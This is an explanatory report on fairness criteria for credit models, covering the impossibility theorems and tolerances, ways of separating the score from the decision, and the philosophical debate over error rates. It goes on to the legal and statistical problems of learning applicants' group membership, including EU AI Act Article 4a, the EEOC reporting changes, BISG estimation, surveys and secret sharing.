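Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues point out in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) that the proof doesn't require calibration at every score, only that each group's average score equals its base rate. So a lender can't avoid the conflict by allowing small calibration errors that cancel out. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated model can equalize one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate, but not two. Zehlike and colleagues explain that even this compromise amounts to making some predictions at random.

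### What each choice costs

Equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity lead to different loans for different people. The table compares the current model with three alternatives.

| | Selection rate (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Approved applicants who repay (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60%, 40% | 80%, 80% | 30%, 13.3% | 80%, 80% |
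| Equalised odds | 56%, 44% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 85.7%, 72.7% |
| Perfect prediction | 60%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Perfect prediction, 500 loans per group | 50%, 50% | 83.3%, 100% | 0%, 16.7% | 100%, 80% |

The model with equalised odds makes 800 good loans and 200 bad ones, as the current model does, but 40 of the defaults move from group A to group B. An approval no longer means the same thing in both groups, because 27% of group B's borrowers default, against 14% of group A's. A loan officer who noticed this might start to distrust applicants from B. The lender also couldn't build this model from its present scores, which don't separate group A's good and bad risks well enough. With those scores, it could equalise the error rates at 80% and 30% by lending to 100 more people in group B who would default, which would help nobody.

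A perfect model satisfies both equal error rates and predictive parity. But to also satisfy demographic parity with 500 loans per group, the lender would have to refuse 100 people in group A it knew would repay and lend to 100 people in group B it knew would default.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their selection rates is the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the second row of the table, that is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The gap closes only when TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves good and bad risks at the same rate and its decisions are no better than random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general result for independence, separation and sufficiency. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one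 of the three, and a perfect score still violates independence.

### Does every system have to be unfair?

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any way of assigning risk scores is open to reasonable complaints of bias, whether a computer or a person does it. It is tempting to go further and say that every such system is unfair. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The groups have different base rates.
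2. Nobody can predict the outcome perfectly.
3. The criteria must hold exactly.
4. One output must satisfy all of them.
5. Every criterion is a genuine demand of fairness.

Recorded base rates can be misleading. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the records contain only arrests. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, COMPAS may be calibrated for arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending. Similarly, if 100 people in group B repaid but the lender recorded them as not repaying, the group's real base rate would be 50%. With equal TPR and PPV, group A's false positive rate would then be 1.5 times group B's instead of 2.25 times. The conflict would be milder, but it would disappear only if the real rates were equal.

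Better predictions also reduce the conflict, because false positive rates fall towards zero in every group as PPV approaches 100%. But COMPAS labelled only about 65% of defendants correctly, and lenders cannot tell from a loan application who will fall ill or lose a job next year.

### Small tolerances

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that a proof about exact equality may not matter much in practice, because real requirements allow some difference between groups. The paper derives a formula for the share of all possible combinations of error rates that keep group differences in false positive rate, false negative rate and overall accuracy within a given tolerance. If γ is the tolerance and g is the gap in base rates, the share is 4γ/g − 4γ²/g². With a tolerance of five percentage points and the loan example's gap of 20, the share is 75%.

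That figure is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes models that are no better than a coin toss. Accuracy is also easier to equalise than PPV. For PPV, Bell and colleagues instead used a computer to count the feasible combinations. They found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a five-point tolerance, they found many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both rates were near 50%.

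They then tested whether, in 16 prediction tasks from five real data sets, they could select a given number of people and keep the error rates and PPV nearly equal across groups. For loan customers in Taiwan, whose default rates were 20.9% for women and 24.2% for men, this was possible however many people they selected. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones, it was never possible. It was also impossible for another exam with a gap of only 6.4 points, because both base rates were low. Base rates usually differ more between groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex, than between groups defined by either one alone, so near-equality is less likely to be possible for them.

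The computer chose these people using their actual outcomes. So the experiment shows that the base rates don't rule out a fair selection, but it doesn't show that anyone could train a model to make one from the available features.

The loan example has an easy solution of this kind, though not an attractive one. If the lender approves only applicants who score 0.9, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
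|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 200 |
| True positive rate | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |

Every difference is now below five percentage points. Bell and colleagues likewise expect the conflict to ease when a system selects fewer people, because it can then choose the safest cases. But the lender now refuses 350 more people who would have repaid. If it earns 300 dollars on a good loan and loses 700 on a bad one, as in the earlier simulation, its profit doesn't change, so it has no financial reason to object. Group A's false positive rate is also still 2.25 times group B's. The system meets the requirement because both rates are small, which is a good reason to specify a minimum true positive rate as well as a maximum gap.

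Tolerances help less with scores. If the average scores in Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions may differ by up to 0.05 between the groups, the two equations still imply that, in each group, people who would repay must score at least 0.75 higher on average than people who would default. The lender's present scores separate them by 0.34 in group A and 0.49 in group B, so a tolerance of 0.05 is far too small for these scores to meet the conditions.

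### Separating the score from the decision

The proofs apply when a single output must meet all the conditions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. They prove that decisions can be produced by applying a given threshold to a calibrated score if, in each group, the share of approved applicants who repay is at least the threshold and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is below it.

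The equalised-odds model in the earlier table meets this test for a threshold of 0.7. The lender could use these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of approved applicants | 0.857 | 0.727 |
| Score of refused applicants | 0.273 | 0.143 |

Each score equals the share of applicants with that score who would repay, so the scores are calibrated. A single threshold of 0.7 then gives both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. At a threshold of 0.75, these rates would no longer be equal across the groups, because the lender would refuse everyone in group B.

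This method gets around the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, and Reich and Vijaykumar report that it eliminated the gap in error rates for COMPAS. In a lending application, it also earned the lender more than leaving out sensitive features did, and approved more creditworthy people. It requires data informative enough for the lender to make decisions with equal error rates in both groups. It doesn't restore predictive parity, because approved applicants from the two groups still repay at different rates. The method also uses each applicant's group to calculate the score, so a US lender using it would risk a disparate treatment claim.

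### Do unequal error rates matter morally?

Some philosophers think a system can violate some of these criteria without being unfair. Brian Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that uses those biases to forecast heads or tails. The predictor treats everyone alike and could not do better. But if the people are split between two rooms with different mixes of coin biases, the forecasts will violate nearly every group criterion. Hedden concludes that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

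Long makes a similar case against equal false positive rates with an example about grading. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The wrong Bs go to 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, who deserved an A in section 2 but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student who deserved an A in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way. Without such a reason, Long argues, Filbert can't complain that his section was treated unfairly.

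The example is less clear than Long suggests. With these numbers, 90% of the As in section 1 are correct but only 60% of those in section 2, so an A does not mean the same thing in both. Perhaps the good papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline, in which case Long is right and moving would not have helped Filbert. But perhaps the teacher expected less of section 2 and read its papers less carefully, in which case Filbert would have had good reason to move. The school can't tell from the false positive rates which explanation is right, but they are a reason to check.

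Long's other argument is stronger. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of arrest instead of detaining them. Equalising the false positive rates would then require Black defendants to have higher scores than white defendants to get the money. If unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would give the court some reason to do this, and it plainly doesn't. Long thinks people found equal error rates attractive in the COMPAS case because equalising them happened to favour the disadvantaged group.

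The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends using error rates to assess fairness. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about people, whereas fairness is mainly about how to treat them, and that unequal error rates suggest something may be wrong with that treatment. Chouldechova's work shows that if a higher-risk label added one year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants, even if the labels were equally reliable for both groups.

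Long and Hellman disagree less than they first appear to. Long accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of injustice, and that a high rate can damage a whole community when many people are in jail for no good reason. Error rates are therefore best used as evidence that an investigation is needed. The specimen requirement largely follows this approach, because a failed test leads to a human review of refusals and a search for a better model. The requirement would be harder to defend if it automatically set different thresholds for the two groups.

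### The "Pokémon theorem"

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that groups are treated alike in every respect, so adding more criteria to a specification cannot provide that guarantee. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan, "Gotta catch 'em all."

Most criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. For example, demographic parity compares the average of a variable that is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many directions. Each criterion checks one direction, and the groups pass if the arrow has no length in that direction. If the groups' data differ at all, the arrow has some length, so even when the groups pass every criterion on a finite list, the arrow must point in a direction the list doesn't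 check, and the groups would fail a new criterion that checked it.

For instance, everyone in one group might earn 30,000 dollars, while half of the other group earns 20,000 and half earns 40,000. The groups would pass a check on average income. A second check, on how widely incomes vary, would reveal the difference, but other pairs of groups would pass both checks and still differ. Similarly, the lender's model satisfies equal opportunity at a threshold of 0.7 but would fail it at 0.5.

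The theorem assumes that the groups' data differ and that the data can take infinitely many values. If a lender uses only four scores, three checks are enough to show that the scores are distributed identically across the groups, because the share of people with the fourth score is whatever remains. The proof covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leaves out individual fairness. Unlike the earlier theorems, this theorem doesn't need unequal base rates. It also holds with a tolerance, as long as the total difference between the groups is large enough compared with the tolerance and the number of checks.

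Its weakness is that it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. If one group lived further from the bank's branches and the lender ignored distance, some criterion would still detect the difference, but nobody would have been wronged. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The number of criteria needed may also be small in practice. In the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two most informative checks was too small to measure, though the researchers chose those checks mathematically rather than from the familiar fairness criteria.

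If a system passes its tests, the team can therefore say that it met the listed criteria on the data used, but shouldn't certify it as "fair". The list should cover the differences that would harm people in this particular decision, since a longer list doesn't guarantee fairness and has drawbacks.

Matsui Smola and Smola calculate that price. For a yes-or-no decision, in each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

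The left side measures how well the decisions separate applicants who would repay from those who would default. If the lender allowed a gap of five percentage points in selection rates and five in error rates, the right side would be 0.10/0.20, or 50 points. To approve 80% of the applicants who would repay, for example, the lender would then have to approve at least 30% of those who would default. In group B, the current model approves 80% of those who would repay and only 13.3% of those who would default. The team can do this calculation before it trains a model, and may find that its tolerances rule out the accuracy the business needs.

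### Choosing a criterion

The most direct way to choose a fairness criterion is to ask who is hurt by each kind of mistake, and how badly. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. Missing a pupil who needs help does more harm than tutoring one who doesn't, so the school should compare how often it misses such pupils in each group. It may also want to select equal shares of privileged and underprivileged pupils. Bell and colleagues also mention decision guides, such as the Fairness Tree, that can help with this choice.

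Long applies the same idea to thresholds. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the value of each result, the best threshold is

(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

With the simulated bank's profit of 300 dollars and loss of 700, this gives 0.7 again. If the lender also counts 400 dollars' worth of harm to each applicant it wrongly refuses, the threshold falls to 700/1,400, or 0.5. The model then fails the specimen requirement, because the lower threshold helps group A's good risks more than group B's. Long would not consider this unfair, because everyone faces the same threshold and the same weighing of harms. The requirement is still useful because it draws attention to the 55 people in group B who would repay but score only 0.1, and better information about them might help more than a different threshold.

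The law narrows the choice of criterion but rarely determines it. The lender may have to defend its selection rates whichever criterion it chooses. Even the equalised-odds model, with a ratio of 0.79, would fall just short of the four-fifths rule. Long's reasoning could support a lower threshold for group B if wrongful refusals hurt its members more, for instance because they have fewer other lenders to turn to. However, a US lender could not safely set a lower threshold for that group.

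Zehlike and colleagues argue that the law often expects a decision-maker to balance conflicting interests instead of satisfying one completely. Their method, FAIM, balances the three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. It computes three new sets of scores for each group, each meeting one condition. The user chooses three weights that add up to 1, and the method combines the sets using optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For example, if the middle-ranked applicant in group B would score 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72 under the three conditions, equal weights would give that applicant 0.66.

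The advantage is that the lender has to state its priorities openly. But nobody can tell from a weight of one third how many reliable borrowers the lender will refuse, so a requirement should set limits on the resulting gaps, and the weights should serve only as a means of meeting those limits. Zehlike and colleagues can't rule out that a mixture makes all three conditions worse, although this didn't happen in their experiments. FAIM also adjusts scores separately for each group, which raises the same legal problem in the United States as Reich and Vijaykumar's method.

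None of these methods measures how much a wrongful refusal matters to the person refused. Bell and colleagues say teams need meaningful conversations with the people a system affects before they choose a metric. These conversations will go better if the lender describes the effects on people instead of presenting formulas. It could explain that moving from the current model to equalised odds would mean 40 fewer defaults in group A and 40 more in group B, with the same number of good loans in each. Some members of group B may want the extra chance of credit, while others may object because they have seen a default harm a family.

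## Finding out who belongs to which group

The comparisons of groups A and B so far have assumed that the lender knows which applicants belong to which group. Real lenders often don't know, and the law may stop them from asking. Without this information, a lender can't tell whether it refuses group B's good risks more often than group A's. But if it collects the data, staff could misuse it or thieves could steal it, and applicants may fear that their answers will count against them.

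Deleting the characteristic from the data doesn't help, because other variables can carry the same information into a decision. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of a government agency that pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents. To find students who register a false address, the agency uses a model with three inputs: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Ethnicity isn't an input, but the agency needs to know the students' ethnicity to check whether the model still singles out one ethnic group. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode probably won't be enough, because they cover all residents, and grant recipients may differ from their neighbours.

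### Who decides what group someone is in

Even when an organisation is allowed to collect the data, it has to decide whose description to use. If someone applies for a US mortgage in person and declines to state their race, federal rules have long required the loan officer to record it based on the applicant's appearance or surname. The officer may record a race the applicant would not have chosen. The categories also change. In 2024 the US government merged its questions on race and Hispanic origin and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom it had previously counted as white.

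Who counts as disabled depends even more on the source of the data. A benefits office records people who meet its eligibility rules, while a doctor records diagnoses. A deaf person who uses sign language may appear in both records and still not think of herself as disabled, and someone with severe depression may appear in neither.

The best source of information about group membership depends on the harm. If the worry is a loan officer's prejudice, the race that the officer perceives matters most. If the worry is that a model relies on credit files that leave out a community's informal loans, the applicant's own description of their race is probably a better guide.

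Recording demographic data late can also hide differences between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) examines US health records in which patients' race is often recorded late. An analyst who compared rates of high blood pressure in Arkansas in early 2018, using only the records that were complete at the time, would have wrongly concluded that Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients had almost the same rate.

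### European law on sensitive data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in principle prohibits organisations from collecting or using certain kinds of personal data, called special categories. These categories only partly match the characteristics that EU discrimination law protects. The table combines van Bekkum's comparison with the GDPR list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*.

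| | EU discrimination directives | GDPR special category |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, usually as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Political opinions, trade-union membership, genetic data | No | Yes |

A lender can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but to compare ethnic groups it needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. One is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone who badly needs a loan may not feel free to say no. Another covers reasons of substantial public interest, but only where an EU or national law provides for it. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that provided such an exception for testing AI.

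A lender also cannot avoid Article 9 by inferring ethnic origin instead of asking for it. In 2022 the European Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's spouse can amount to processing special-category data, because the name can reveal sexual orientation. By the same logic, ethnic origin inferred from a surname is special-category data too.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader provision, Article 4a. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

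Article 4a allows the use of such data only where strictly necessary, and sets six conditions.

| Condition | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The lender first considers whether it can run the test without knowing anyone's ethnic origin |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and the marketing department's software cannot read the file |
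| (c) Strict and documented control of access | Only authorised testers with a duty of confidentiality can open the file, and a log records each use |
| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access for them | The lender cannot send the file to the company that built its model |
| (e) Deletion after correction of the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first | The lender sets an end date in advance and keeps to it |
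| (f) A record of why the data was strictly necessary | The lender writes down why nothing less sensitive would have worked |

Condition (e) complicates the specimen requirement, which calls for a test every quarter and defines repayment over 24 months. The lender needs a retention period of more than two years to learn whether today's applicants repay. If it finds and corrects a bias sooner, it must delete the data, and would then need to ask new applicants for theirs to check that the correction lasts.

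The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it, on the same conditions, to organisations that use those systems (deployers), and to providers and deployers of AI that is not high-risk. These organisations may use the data to look for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but they are not required to look for it. The extension matters to a lender that buys its credit model, because the lender has the applicants but the old text allowed only the vendor to use ethnic data. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can start testing before their duties under Article 10 begin in December 2027.

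### The dispute over Article 4a

The EU justifies the change in the preamble to the amending law by arguing that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also do serious harm. It gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences and ends up excluding certain groups.

Civil-rights groups wanted the European Parliament to reject the law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European Digital Rights network and eight other organisations, objects that Article 4a will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also argues that pseudonymisation gives weak protection, because a detailed record can identify a person even without a name, and AI tools are making this easier. Finally, it argues that regulators will struggle to see how companies use the data in systems that aren't high-risk,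 because most of the AI Act's duties do not apply to those systems.

The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, agrees that developers must find and correct bias. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, it objects that organisations can use people's data without their consent and will largely judge for themselves whether they need it. It notes that people often reuse data for other purposes, and that a ban on reuse achieves little if nobody checks. EDF also questions whether the exchange is fair, since disabled people could end up supplying data for nothing while companies profit from it. This data can include a person's face, movements and signing style for a sign-language system, or unusual voices for speech recognition.

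The objection about consent is hard to accommodate, because the people who refuse are probably not a random sample. If people who have suffered discrimination are the most reluctant to answer, a test that relies on consent will miss the cases it is meant to find. The objection about oversight is stronger. Data-protection authorities can demand the written reasons that condition (f) requires, but they first need to know that a company holds such a file, and the company will not normally have to tell them. A duty to notify the authority before testing would have solved much of this problem without making the tests less accurate.

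### American rules for lenders and employers

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, on the theory that lenders cannot misuse information they don't have. The main exception is mortgages, where lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. A lender may also ask as part of a self-test, a study it designs to check its own compliance. The specimen requirement relies on applicants' own descriptions, so for ordinary personal loans a US lender could use it only within a self-test.

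Large employers, by contrast, have had to report such data since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had to file the EEO-1 form every year (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The form gave the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories.

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending its requirement that employers report data on workers' race and sex, and 2–1 on 8 December to finalise the change. Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026) reports that the rule also ends similar reports from unions, public schools and state and local governments. The rule does not affect state reporting laws in California, Illinois and Massachusetts.

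The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to compel data it does not need. She also said that companies had used the data to justify hiring and promoting people by race or sex. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), Lucas says the agency can still subpoena such data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said that discrimination would become harder to prove.

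The EEOC used the reports mainly to decide whom to investigate, and a subpoena is a poor substitute for that. The agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, told NPR that the reports helped staff see quickly which employers to focus on. The reports alone were rarely enough to prove discrimination.

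The change has less effect on testing hiring software, because the EEO-1 counted employees and could not show how often a tool rejected applicants from each group. Employers keep data on applicants under the separate Uniform Guidelines, and DirectEmployers noted in July that the proposal did not change those records. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the EEOC that many companies plan to keep collecting workforce data anyway, to help them follow discrimination law.

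### Estimating membership from a surname and an address

A lender that cannot ask applicants their race can estimate it. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines evidence from a person's surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes BISG as a formal version of older practices that used only the surname or only the address. Regulators have used BISG in enforcement, as when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on it in a 2013 case against the car-loan company Ally, which settled for $98 million.

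Let r be a group, s a surname and g the area where someone lives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of each common surname, which supplies P(r | s). It doesn't publish where the members of each race with a particular surname live, so P(g | r, s) is unknown. BISG gets around this by assuming that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. P(g | r, s) then equals P(g | r), the share of the whole group that lives in the area, which census figures do supply. Writing the denominator as a sum over all groups k gives the working formula:

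P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) × P(g | k)

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 3% of all members of B and 1% of all members of A. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is

0.6 × 0.03 / (0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.018 / 0.022 = 82%

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Of 1,000 people with this surname, 600 belong to B and 400 to A. About 18 of the 600 and 4 of the 400 live in the district, so about 18 of the 22 people there with this surname belong to B.

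The calculation can also begin with the address. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) does this for voters in California, which does not record race at registration. It starts from the racial make-up of each voter's area and then updates it with the voter's surname. If groups A and B are equally large overall, the example district is 75% B, and updating with the surname again gives 82%.

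A later version of the method, BIFSG, adds first names. In April 2026 the Census Bureau released figures for 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names that occurred at least 100 times in the 2020 census, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). Standard BISG treats all unlisted surnames alike. The paper's method instead predicts the race distribution of a rare name with an embedding model, which represents names as lists of numbers so that it can learn from similar names.

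### How accurate the estimates are

The accuracy of this kind of estimate differs widely between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* reports scores of 93.6 for Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. The paper also tests BIFSG as a substitute for the race records that arrive late, and concludes that it is not a complete solution.

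The assumption that surname and address are unrelated within a group can also fail. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points to women who take the surname of a husband of another race, since the surname then reflects his race instead of theirs. If the method misses many of these women, and they differ from other women in their group, its estimate for the group will be wrong by

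m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ) / (m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aₒ) × δ

Here m is the share of the group's women who have such a surname. The method assigns these women to the group with probability aₘ and the group's other women to it with probability aₒ. The last term, δ, is the other women's average outcome minus the average outcome of the women with such a surname.

For example, suppose that 20% of the women in group B have a husband's surname typical of group A. The lender approves 60% of these women and 40% of the other women in B, so the true approval rate for women in B is 44%. If the method recognises 30% of the women with such surnames as members of B and 90% of the others, the formula gives an error of −2.5 percentage points, so the lender would estimate a rate of 41.5%. This error alone is half of the specimen requirement's five-point tolerance. The error disappears if no women have such surnames, if the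 method recognises both kinds of women equally well, or if both have the same approval rate.

### Why an estimated gap can be too large or too small

To compare groups using probabilities of membership, the lender can either assign each person to the most likely group (thresholding) or split each person between the groups (weighting). With weighting, an applicant who is 82% likely to belong to B counts as 0.82 of a member of B and 0.18 of a member of A.

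Both methods can give badly wrong results even when every probability is correct. Suppose that the 2,000 applicants come from two districts and that the lender can infer their group only from their addresses. District 1 has 750 applicants from A and 250 from B, and district 2 has the reverse. The lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B overall. It could reach those rates by approving 70% of everyone in district 1 and 30% of everyone in district 2, whatever their group, or by approving 60% of A and 40% of B in both districts.

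| | Approval depends on district | Approval depends on group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in district 1 | 70% | 55% |
| Approval rate in district 2 | 30% | 45% |
| True gap between A and B | 20 points | 20 points |
| Gap by thresholding | 40 points | 10 points |
| Gap by weighting | 20 points | 5 points |

Thresholding treats everyone in district 1 as a member of A and everyone in district 2 as a member of B, so its estimate is the gap between the districts. This is twice the true gap in the first case and half of it in the second. Weighting gives the true gap in the first case but only a quarter of it in the second.

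*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains when each error occurs. The error from weighting depends on how the lender treats people the method cannot tell apart, such as neighbours with the same surname. If the lender approves members of B less often than their neighbours in A, weighting understates the gap, and if it approves them more often, weighting overstates it. On real mortgage applications from people whose race the researchers knew, thresholding generally overstated disparities by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold, while weighting tended to understate them. Weighting is therefore least reliable for detecting the most obvious kind of discrimination, in which a lender treats two otherwise similar neighbours differently because of their race.

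A better formula cannot solve the lender's problem, because such data are generally consistent with a range of disparities. Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved this in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* and showed how to calculate the range. In the example, approval rates of 55% and 45% in the two districts are consistent with anything from a 60-point gap in favour of A to a 40-point gap in favour of B. Surnames would narrow the range, because they separate the groups better than two districts do. A lender that reports only a single estimated gap hides this uncertainty and should publish the range as well.

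### Asking people directly

A voluntary survey lets people describe themselves, and it can cover characteristics that BISG does not, such as disability or religion. However, some people don't answer. Suppose the lender surveys group B after its decisions, and 300 of the 400 approved applicants reply but only 150 of the 600 refused ones do. Among those who reply, 67% received a loan, although the approval rate for the whole group is 40%. The lender would conclude that group B does better than group A.

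If a lender asks applicants which group they belong to before it makes a decision, the result can't affect their answers, because nobody knows it yet. The lender also has to keep the answers away from the staff and software that make the decision, and convince applicants that it does so. Even then, people who distrust banks may leave the question blank, so the lender should report how many applicants left it blank and how often it approved them.

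### Keeping the answers away from the lender

Some applicants may be more willing to tell an independent body which group they belong to than to tell a lender. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) proposed that a trusted third party hold the sensitive data. The lender would send it a list of decisions with application numbers, and the third party would match them to the applicants' groups and return only the approval rate for each group.

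The home-rental company Airbnb has had an outside partner in the United States look at guests' first names and profile photos and record the race that a host would probably perceive. Airbnb reported in 2022 that guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, against 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. Perceived race was the right measure because the hosts who accepted or declined bookings saw the same names and photos. It would be much less informative about a credit model that doesn't use photos.

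A third party can still leak information through its results. If it reports 400 approved members of B on Monday and 401 on Tuesday, and the lender approved one more person in between, the lender learns that person's group. Under European law, condition (d) of Article 4a appears to stop a lender from passing on ethnic data it already holds. A third party could collect the data from applicants itself, but Article 4a gives permission to providers and deployers, and an independent auditor may be neither.

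Encrypted computation reduces the need to trust anyone. In one version, called secret sharing, the applicant's own device turns the applicant's group into two random-looking numbers. Membership of B counts as 1 and might become 7,381 and 2,620, which add up to 10,001. Membership of A counts as 0 and might become 4,906 and 5,094, which add up to 10,000. Only the last four digits of each sum matter. The lender receives the first number and an auditor the second, and neither can tell the applicant's group from its number alone. To count the approved members of B, the lender and the auditor each add up their numbers for all approved applicants, then combine the two totals. If the last four digits of the result are 0400, then 400 approved applicants belong to B.

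Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Blind Justice* that such techniques can also train a model to meet a fairness criterion and check that the lender really uses that model. The method fails if the lender and the auditor secretly share their numbers. It also can't correct a false or missing answer, so it has the same problem with non-response as an ordinary survey. Like the third party's totals, these totals can still reveal individuals unless the lender and auditor add a little random noise, which makes the rates for small groups less reliable.

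### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of invented records that preserve the patterns of real ones. EDF gives the example of replacing Anna, a 35-year-old electrician, with Betty, a 36-year-old plumber. Condition (a) requires an organisation to consider such data before it uses real data.

Synthetic data is useful for testing software. A team can create 2,000 applicants with a known gap of 20 points between groups and check that its monitoring program finds the gap. But synthetic records can't show how the lender treats real people unless they were built from real records that include group membership, which someone had to collect first. If the original records lacked it, any gap between groups in the synthetic version is its designer's assumption. EDF adds that synthetic data can repeat the gaps and mistakes of its source.

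### Combining methods

A small amount of direct information can make a large set of estimates much more useful. A US lender could apply BISG to all its applicants and, as a self-test, ask a random sample of them to state their race. Within the sample, it could compare approval rates for members of groups A and B who have similar BISG probabilities. If the lender approves the members of B less often, its weighted estimate of the approval gap among all applicants is too low, and the sample indicates roughly by how much. The sample has to include plenty of people from both groups at each level of probability, so the lender may need to ask several thousand applicants to get a few hundred useful comparisons.

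## Proxies for protected characteristics

Many lenders try to prevent discrimination by deleting the column that records each applicant's group. Researchers call this blindness, or fairness through unawareness. It rules out the crudest form of disparate treatment, but it fails when the remaining columns reveal the group.

### Why deleting the column does not work

Suppose that 80% of group A live in the South district and 80% of group B live in the North district, and that where people live has no effect on whether they repay. As in the loan example, 60% of applicants from A and 40% of applicants from B would repay, and these rates are the same in both districts.

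| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay out of all applicants | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Group B, would repay out of all applicants | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 |
| Both groups together | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

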